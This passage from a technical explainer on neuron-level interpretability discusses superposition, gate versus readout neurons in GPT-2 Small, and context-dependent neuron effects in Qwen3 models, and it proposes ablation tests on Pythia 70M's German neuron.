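The researchers then repeated another of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In this one, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it can do by first identifying the state as Texas. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups of transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

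According to automatically generated descriptions, the 23 neurons include two early neurons for "capital", one specific to English and one multilingual, and a similar pair for "state". This is a small parallel with the multilingual results, so neurons as well as directions may separate shared meaning from language.

Neurons have the practical advantage of being parts of the model itself. A dictionary takes extra training, leaves some of the activations unexplained, and may split one feature into several. However, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also traced connections, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

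### What a small circuit does not settle

A small set of neurons can be enough for one task even if each neuron has unrelated roles elsewhere. The neuron that best matched the Arabic feature might well appear in a small circuit for Arabic text, because its responses to Korean and Russian would not matter there. Finding a small circuit for one task is therefore weak evidence that its neurons are monosemantic. The agreement test also uses short English sentences, whereas a context signal has to work across long passages and many kinds of text.

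Stefan Heimersheim raised related doubts in a reply to Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that neurons have clearer meanings than researchers supposed. He agrees that better interpretation can make a neuron look less polysemantic. For example, a neuron in an image model that seems to respond to both cars and dogs may really respond to V-shaped pictures. But he expects that neurons won't be enough to understand language models, and he disagrees with Arora and colleagues here too.

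Heimersheim's main argument for superposition is that language models seem to carry out more separate computations than they have neurons, including looking up facts, which would be impossible if every neuron did only one thing. He also worries that looking at a neuron's strongest activations gives a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does, although he is waiting for a technical report on the essay's claim that weak activations matter less. He is unconvinced by the essay's evidence against superposition from layers retrained with as few as 10 neurons, because superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons.

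Some of the disagreement comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways a model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, a model has two features and two neurons, but the feature directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features are at right angles to each other and do not interfere.

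Bricken and colleagues give another example, which fits languages well. A neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts that never occur together, each with its own next token. If the neuron detects only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron covers two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

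Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed a method that uses a different unit of analysis. It divides a model's parameters into simple components, only a few of which the model needs on any given input. One experiment used such components to remove a model's ability in German while preserving English and other languages. Heimersheim asks whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well. That comparison would help show whether the choice of unit matters in practice.

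The German neuron in Pythia 70M would be a good test case for the dispute. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the neurons in layer 3 and look for a German feature. If neuron 669 had a coefficient close to 1 in that feature's direction, the neuron would be the right unit, at least for this context. If the direction included many other neurons, ablating the whole direction should damage the model's predictions of the 189 German trigrams more than ablating neuron 669 alone, and the neuron's published effects would underestimate how much later layers depend on the German signal.

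## Telling a gate from a readout in two studies of 2026

A neuron that is active whenever a later computation runs may be a gate, which controls that computation, or only a readout, whose activation reveals the model's state but has no effect on later computation.

A gate and a readout are easy to confuse because every later layer reads the same residual stream. Suppose earlier layers have written a German signal into the stream, and neuron A reads it and becomes active. A unit two layers later also reads the signal directly, but is active only when the start of a German trigram is present too. Neuron A is then active whenever the unit is, but switching A off does not affect the unit.

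### Seven consensus neurons and neuron 2123

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, and then in *Darkness Visible*, studied the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons. He first fitted the best linear approximation to the layer, then looked for neurons that behave differently on tokens where the approximation is good and tokens where it is poor. Seven neurons are active on most tokens, especially where it is good. Balogh calls them consensus neurons and labels each with a linguistic property:

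| Neuron | Share of tokens on which it is active | Label | Label in the earlier paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | continuing clauses | general punctuation |
| 2361 | 84% | syntactic elaboration | subordinate clauses |
| 2460 | 86% | relations, with words such as "into" and "per" | content words |
| 2928 | 91% | lists and sequences | none |
| 1831 | 81% | continuing topics | none |
| 1245 | 86% | roles such as "leadership" | none |
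| 2600 | 79% | concrete references, such as dates and names | none |

The labels are guesses based on the tokens that activate each neuron most, and the labels for neurons 2 and 2460 differ between the two papers.

Neuron 2123 does the reverse. It fires on 11.3 percent of tokens, mostly where few of the seven are active. Balogh also removed the output of the whole layer and measured the effect on perplexity:

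| Consensus neurons active | Share of tokens | How often neuron 2123 fires | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

From these figures, neuron 2123 looks like a switch that brings in the rest of the layer when the usual processing isn't enough.

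### Why neuron 2123 is a readout

Setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent at every level of consensus. Forcing it to fire where the consensus neurons agreed had no measurable effect. Tokens on which the neuron is inactive can't have diluted the first result, because it fires on nearly all tokens in the top row of the table. Balogh therefore describes the neuron as a diagnostic readout and compares it to a vote counter.

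Other neurons that fire alongside neuron 2123 could have made up for its absence, but *Darkness Visible* also reports the effect of zeroing neurons in groups. Zeroing neuron 2123 together with four neurons that nearly always fire with it raised perplexity by only 0.2 percent. Zeroing all 20 neurons that Balogh associates with the exceptional tokens raised it by 2.1 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for removing the whole layer. Most of the layer's effect must therefore come from neurons outside this group.

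The neuron's position leads to the same conclusion. All neurons in a feed-forward layer read the same input at the same time, so neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons can't switch each other on or off. Neuron 2123 also has no later layer to gate. The apparent switch must come from the neurons' shared input.

A neuron in the last layer can change the effect of other components in one way, through the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the stream before it computes the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which write large vectors in directions that barely affect the logits. These vectors increase the stream's norm, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. If the correct token leads its only competitor by 4 in the logits, halving the scale cuts the lead to 2 and lowers the token's probability from 0.98 to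 0.88.

To isolate this route, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its mean activation, once with the scale free to change and once with it held constant. For some of the six selected entropy neurons, most of the effect on the loss disappeared when the scale was constant. For 100 random neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small changed the loss substantially. Neurons in the last layer can therefore matter, so the null result for neuron 2123 is more informative.

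### A neuron that turns down an attention head

Gurnee and colleagues found a better candidate for a gate in a GPT-2 Medium model. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 affects how much one head in layer 5 attends to the marker that opens the text. Attention weights sum to one, so more weight on the marker leaves less for other tokens. For the median head in this model, the vector the head takes from the marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so the head's output becomes much smaller when more of its attention goes to the marker.

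The researchers deleted the neuron's contribution from the input to this one head and changed nothing else. When the neuron had been active, deleting its contribution reduced attention to the marker and increased the head's output. This is direct evidence that the neuron controls how strongly a later component responds to the text. It doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on that control.

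### How far to trust the GPT-2 Small study

The claim that neuron 2123 is not a gate is fairly safe, because it follows from the neuron's position as well as from the ablation. The broader claim that the layer routes tokens along two paths is based on one author's work on one layer, using only Wikipedia text.

As controls, Balogh tested an untrained copy of the model, which showed no such pattern, and 1,000 random groups, each of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. In the real group, the rare neuron's firing rate varied by 94.3 percentage points with the number of active consensus neurons, compared with at most 53.5 in the random groups. This comparison favours the real group, however, because Balogh had selected its neurons for large and opposite responses to the same property of tokens. Selecting the best group on half the text and testing it on the other half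 would be a fairer control.

The two papers' basic measurements also conflict. In both, neuron 2123 fires on 11.3 percent of tokens, but firing means an activation above 0.1 in the earlier paper and above 1.0 in the later one. With the 1.0 threshold, the earlier paper's figure is 6.2 percent. Both measurements used about 500,000 tokens from the same collection, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

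Balogh also concludes that the layer is slightly harmful when all seven consensus neurons are active, because it lowers the average probability of the correct token there. Yet removing it raised perplexity by 10.1 percent. Both results can hold if, for example, the layer lowers one correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises another's from 0.01 to 0.05. The average probability then falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.61. Skipping the layer when all seven neurons are active, as Balogh suggests, could therefore make the model worse by the usual measure.

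These papers don't establish whether larger models have a similar pattern. Balogh tested the same neuron numbers in GPT-2 Medium and Large and didn't find it, but similar neurons in separately trained models wouldn't be expected to have the same numbers. He acknowledges this and leaves a proper search for later.

### One write with different effects

In the GPT-2 Small study, a neuron's activity matched a change in processing that it didn't cause. *When Every Choice Is Correct* starts with a neuron that clearly affects the output and examines why its effect varies between prompts. It covers three related models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. When these models choose a number from a range, they strongly prefer some numbers even though all of them are valid.

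The researchers selected one neuron in layer 29 of each model. When they set it to zero and asked for a number from 1 to 40, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2 to 77 percent in Qwen3-4B, from 0 to 69 percent in the Instruct model, and from 15 to 95 percent in Qwen3-8B.

The neuron's write weights are the same in every prompt, so a given change in its activation always adds the same vector to the stream. To measure what this does to the answer, the researchers moved the activation a little below and above a common value z and calculated the response

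K = [ℓ(z − h) − ℓ(z + h)] / 2h

Here h is the size of the step, and ℓ is the list of log-probabilities for the first digits 1 to 9, with their average subtracted. The response is a list of nine numbers, positive for digits whose log-probability rises relative to the average when the activation falls. The direct response includes only the effect of the neuron's own write on the output, while the full response also includes the effects of the changes it causes in later layers.

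The researchers compared responses across seven number ranges using the cosine, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern and 0 when they are at right angles. They then repeated the measurement with the outputs of the later feed-forward layers fixed at their values from the same prompt before the change. Those layers still contributed what they had computed about the prompt, but they could no longer react to the neuron.

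| | Qwen3-4B | Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct responses, mean cosine between ranges | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Full responses, mean cosine between ranges | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Difference between ranges removed by holding later layers | 69% | 60% | 85% |
| Squared difference between instructions removed by holding later layers | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Difference between contexts removed by blocking ten late neurons | 8% | 2% | 20% |

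The fourth row compares ordinary requests with requests to give every number an equal chance, so its percentages don't describe the ranges in the first three rows. They are also percentages of squared differences, so removing 96 percent still leaves about a fifth of the typical difference (the square root of 0.04 is 0.2).

The low cosines in the real models show that the context changes which digits benefit, whereas a simple gate would change only the size of the effect. Suppose there are only three digits and the response is (2, −1, −1) in one context. If a second context halves the neuron's effect, the response becomes (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the cosine is still 1. If the second context gives (1, 1, −2) instead, the neuron helps the second digit as well as the first, and the cosine is 0.5. In Qwen3-4B, the response changed in both size and pattern between the two kinds of instruction. Scaling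 the response by 0.74 gave the best match, but 38 percent of the change was in the pattern.

### What the late layers contribute

These results are evidence of an interaction between the prompt and the neuron's signal. If their effects simply added, changing the neuron's activation would have the same effect in every prompt. However, the numerical neuron corresponds to the trigram in the German circuit rather than to the German neuron, because it is a signal whose effect depends on context. The study doesn't identify a neuron that supplies that context.

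On average, the numerical neuron itself carries little of the context. The researchers replaced its activation in an ordinary request with its value from an equal-chance request, and vice versa. Averaged over all swaps, the answers moved 0.1 to 1.7 percent of the way towards those for the other request, depending on the model. But 7 to 13 percent of the swaps moved more than a tenth of the probability to different answers, sometimes towards the other request's answers and sometimes away from them.

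The ten late neurons supplied between 18 and 42 percent of the size of the response but little of its variation between contexts. Evidently, the units with a large effect are not always the ones that make the effect depend on the prompt. Another small group might account for more of the variation, and the comparison with whole layers is uneven because the layers contain far more neurons. Still, the result makes a single switch a less likely explanation than many units that each react somewhat differently in each context.

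A more detailed experiment on Qwen3-4B shows the late layers treating similar signals differently. The researchers changed the attention output in layer 33 in two ways, separately altering a single head and the other 31 heads. The two changes initially raised the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit by similar amounts, 0.022 and 0.023. At the model's output, the effects were 0.153 and 0.034. Holding the feed-forward outputs of layers 34 and 35 fixed reduced this gap from 0.119 to 0.0025.

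The researchers had chosen that prompt because it was the only one in which changing a neuron had switched the preferred answer, from 17 to 15. They then tried 12 new wordings, and only one met their conditions for the test. With that wording, the gap fell from 0.147 to 0.010. The evidence for the table is broader but less well documented, since only summary figures survive. Those measurements also include no comparison with other neurons, so the late layers may respond to any signal from layer 29 in much the same way.

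### The two-by-two test

Holding later layers fixed would also strengthen the four-way test of the German neuron in Pythia 70M, which varies whether the German signal is on and whether the start of a trigram is present. Researchers would run the four conditions twice, once as usual and once with the outputs of layers 4 and 5 held at the values they take on the same text when the neuron has its English activation.

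The table gives invented values for how much switching the German signal on would raise the logit of the trigram's ending:

| What the neuron does | No trigram, layers free | Trigram, layers free | No trigram, layers held | Trigram, layers held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct boost to German tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct boost and an ungated later boost | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
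| Direct boost and a gate in later layers | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only the gate makes the first two columns differ, and this difference is the interaction term. It should disappear when layers 4 and 5 are held fixed. The final rescaling could still leave a small difference, which researchers could remove by fixing the scale, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

If the interaction appears, researchers could next hold only part of the later layers. If holding a few units in layer 5 removes most of the interaction, the gate is concentrated in those units. If the interaction shrinks gradually as they hold more units, the gating is spread out, and any single unit would appear to gate very little.

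Interventions should keep activations within their natural range. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't know. Pushing the feature far beyond its natural range made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values within that range barely changed the model's behaviour.

Researchers should also run the test on both German and English text, because removing a signal and adding it can have very different effects when other neurons carry the same information. Che and Li allow for this by measuring how much removing a feature destroys and how much restoring it recovers after an earlier disruption, then using the larger value.

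Researchers could use other neurons in layer 3 as a baseline by scaling their activations so that each writes a vector of the same length. One such neuron isn't enough, because in the numerical study the matched neuron for Qwen3-4B also shifted the balance between 17 and 15 in all 18 prompts, though in the opposite direction to the selected neuron.
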